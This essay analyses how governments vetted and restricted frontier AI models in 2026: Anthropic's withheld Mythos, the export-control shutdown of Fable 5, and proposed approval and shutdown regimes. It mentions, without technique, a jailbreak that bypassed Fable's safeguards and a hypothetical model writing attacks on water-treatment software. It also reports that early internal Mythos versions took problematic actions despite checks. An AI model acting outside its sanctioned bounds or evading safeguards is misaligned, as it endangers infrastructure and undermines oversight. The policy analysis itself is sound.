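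Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had judged the catastrophic risks to be low, didn't require it to restrict access to Mythos. One advantage of leaving managers discretion is therefore that they could act on a danger that the company's best-known safety rules would have let them ignore. But another chief executive with the same test results could have sold the model to anyone, and Hatheway objects that a safety regime can't depend on who runs a company. Outsiders also couldn't appeal Anthropic's decision. A software maintainer who wasn't on its list couldn't insist on using Mythos to check their own code.

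The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before the launch, the company had doubled its cybersecurity safeguards staff, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners.

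Anthropic has kept this division between general and restricted release. In September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Temporarily withholding the first Mythos allowed time to build safeguards and fix vulnerable software.

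### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers would let the government test certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. The order gives officials no power to stop a release when the 30 days end, and it expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

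Ten days later the government stopped one anyway. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

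The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, who had led the White House's work on AI, said that the technique could turn the model into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

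Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. If so, Fable added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, and the government has not publicly identified a specific threat. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument.

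The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of a hosted model sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these controls. The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein found the department's authority plausible, most clearly over the weights, but those had never left Anthropic's servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on 23 June.

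On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The two sides negotiated in private, so the next company can't use these terms to learn what it would have to do.

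The next company was OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't think such a process should "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

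### Licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although Congress never authorised it. People with quite different politics agree. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that some form of licensing system might be necessary but calls this "the worst version of one", because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Just Security, a publication on law and national security, notes that a compulsory permit scheme would need authority from an existing statute or a new law.

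Formally, no American developer needs a permit, and OpenAI could have refused the request. But refusing would have been very risky, because the government had shut down a rival's models two weeks earlier. "Licensing" fairly describes what happened that summer for models whose hacking ability worried officials. It is harder to judge whether the word describes later releases, because the administration completed the framework in August and kept it secret. It was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

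The secrecy of the review process matters more than its label. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release. But a developer can't find out which abilities trigger a review, when the 30 days start, whether officials can extend them or where to appeal. About 100 organisations had early access under the process, and nobody outside it knows how officials chose them. De Mooy notes that officials used to publish the key lengths covered by encryption export rules while keeping their own methods classified. The NSA could similarly publish the categories of hacking ability that trigger a review.

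A hidden veto can also damage voluntary cooperation. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing findings with CAISI, the government's testing centre, if those findings can lead to a shutdown.

### What Congress, California and Anthropic have proposed

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make government testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to give the Energy Department code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy such a model or publish its weights without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Over a year, that minimum would take less than 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, which casts doubt on the claim in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that the penalty would hurt even the largest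 companies.

According to Biometric Update, the bill would require developers to take part in testing but would set no standard that a model had to meet. A developer that handed over everything required could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests. The department would then have to recommend a permanent system, which might include licences.

The FRONTIER Act would let the federal government pause a model that posed a "present or impending catastrophic risk", according to the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*. Another bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down problematic models. These powers are more useful once a model is already attacking something than before its release, when a worrying test result rarely shows that a catastrophe is impending.

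Anthropic has taken several positions on when the government should be able to block a model's release. In June, two days before the shutdown, Dario Amodei called for compulsory outside testing covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if the testing showed "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. But a confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, set a much higher bar for blocking a model. The government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

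A court test protects companies from a repeat of 12 June, but under it officials would probably lose any case that rested only on failed tests. A judge could instead apply the June standard and ask whether an independent test had found an unacceptable risk under criteria the government had already published.

In November Amodei went further, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the government should be able to block risky training as well as release. Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but still opposes a general pause.

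The same month, California's expert panel recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. CalMatters reported that developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can switch them off. The panel also wants the deadline for reporting critical incidents cut from 15 days to 48 hours. According to the governor's summary in Random Lengths News, the state would gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the shutdown power. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would threaten the reporting rule, but it doesn't obviously cover shutdown orders.

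Two other proposals deal mainly with procedure. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of broad, continuing harm before the government could suspend a public model. Congress would get the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants a new agency to conduct a 30-day review before release, and a 72-hour review in emergencies. The agency would choose a remedy in proportion to the problem:

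| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who misuse the model | Narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can get around | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes them |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Fable belonged in the first row by Anthropic's account and in the third or fourth by Sacks's. In June there was no agreed way to settle which was right, and developing one is a job for researchers rather than legislators. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could find it. A statute could require officials to use a published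 scale of this kind without fixing its contents.

### One failed test under three arrangements

Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans to release its model Heron 2 on day 31. On day 6, its testers find a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attacks on water-treatment software in 12 of 40 attempts. Larkfield had set a limit of 2 before testing. Its engineers can build a better filter by day 24, but they need ten more days to test it.

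| Day | Company alone | Early access without a veto | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larkfield starts its final tests | Government testers start too | The agency's 30-day review starts |
| 6 | The safety team tells the chief executive | Larkfield may tell the officials, or they may find the jailbreak themselves | Larkfield must tell the agency |
| 10 | The chief executive keeps the launch date | Officials ask Larkfield to wait | The agency asks for a plan to fix the filter |
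| 20 | A rival releases a similar model | Larkfield tells officials it can't wait | Larkfield asks for a faster decision, and the agency refuses |
| 24 | Tests of the new filter begin | Officials test it as well | The agency tests it as well |
| 30 | Larkfield has six days of results | The officials' access period ends | The agency allows release to vetted customers only, and gives its reasons in writing |
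| 31 | Public release | Public release, unless Larkfield gives in | Release to vetted customers |
| 34 | The tests finish | The tests finish | The tests finish, and the agency checks them |
| 36 | The model has been public for five days | The model has been public for five days | Public release, if the filter passed |

If the filter passes, Larkfield has lost five days of public sales under the approval arrangement. If it fails, a tool for attacking water systems is already on the open market under the first two arrangements, and Larkfield must withdraw a product that customers have started to rely on. Under early access, officials knew about the danger for weeks but could only make requests of Larkfield. They might then use an emergency order on day 32, when it would do the most damage to customers.

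The approval column assumes that the agency meets its deadline. De Mooy wants a model to go ahead by default when the review period runs out, so that officials can't block it by doing nothing. But an overworked agency could then let a dangerous model through, and CAISI has only about 30 staff, according to Rasser. A statute could instead base the default on the test results. A model that stayed within every published threshold could be released, while one that exceeded a threshold, such as Heron 2, would get a short, fixed extension of its review.

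### Capture, politics and delay

Many people fear that large companies would come to control any agency that approves models. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Rasser replies that the existing system is easier to capture. The June shutdown began when the head of Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, took his researchers' findings to a cabinet secretary. No independent body checked them first. This is a good argument for an open process over a private one, but it doesn't address the worry that big companies can bear a month's review more easily than small ones. Exempting small developers and funding the agency from taxes rather than industry fees would both help with that.

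Political misuse is the more serious danger. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, so some observers saw the June order as retaliation. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee, but not the other's, early access to a model before an election. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that a government able to delay a company's revenue could extract concessions that restrict speech.

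Written findings and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder, since Lutnick would have had to justify the order of 12 June. But judges are often reluctant to second-guess classified evidence. An automatic expiry date may therefore protect companies better than an appeal, because it limits the damage even when a court defers to the government. If officials could consider only specified dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would also find it harder to bargain over what a model may say.

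Approval also delays useful models. RANE warns that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Rasser answers that most of a 30-day review would run alongside tests that companies already do. As a rough example, if each day's delay of Heron 2 costs Larkfield and its customers $10 million, a 30-day delay costs $300 million, which is worth paying if the review removes at least a 3% chance of a $10 billion accident. If the review overlaps with the company's tests and adds only five days, the delay costs $50 million and the review needs to remove only a 0.5% chance. A review is therefore much easier to justify if it starts early than if it starts when the company is ready to sell.

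### Internal use and open release

A rule about release doesn't apply to a model that a company keeps for itself. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company formally announced it. Anthropic reports that early internal versions took a few problematic actions despite the 24-hour check. Under the June order, the 30-day period comes before a release to outside partners, so a company that never plans such a release has no deadline for giving the government access. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, recommended that the NSA explicitly consider models that companies never intend to release. Companies may keep their strongest models private because the risk of misuse is so high.

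California's proposed cap and Amodei's wait are aimed at this gap. If Larkfield finished a much stronger model on 1 March, a wait of 60 to 90 days would prevent it from using that model to build a successor until some time between 30 April and 30 May. Evaluators could test the model in the meantime. If the company produced a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait would take up half of that time, although staff could keep using the older model.

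The main difficulty is defining what the company may not do. Engineers might ask the new model to fix one error in a training program or to design the whole program, and whoever writes the rule must decide which of these to prohibit. Inspectors would also need the company's internal logs to check whether it had complied. California's panel would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which inspectors could use as a starting point.

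Once people have downloaded an open model, a shutdown order can't reach their copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that one developer can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Approval before release is therefore most valuable for open models. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers them, but it couldn't stop a laboratory in China from publishing its own weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at particular chokepoints.

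The case for restricting an ability is weaker when foreign models already have it. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws as Fable, so removing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. The case is stronger when an American model is well ahead, as Mythos seemed to be in April, but even then a restriction helps only while the lead lasts. Whoever holds a model back should have a plan for using that time, such as giving access to the people who can repair the software it can break.
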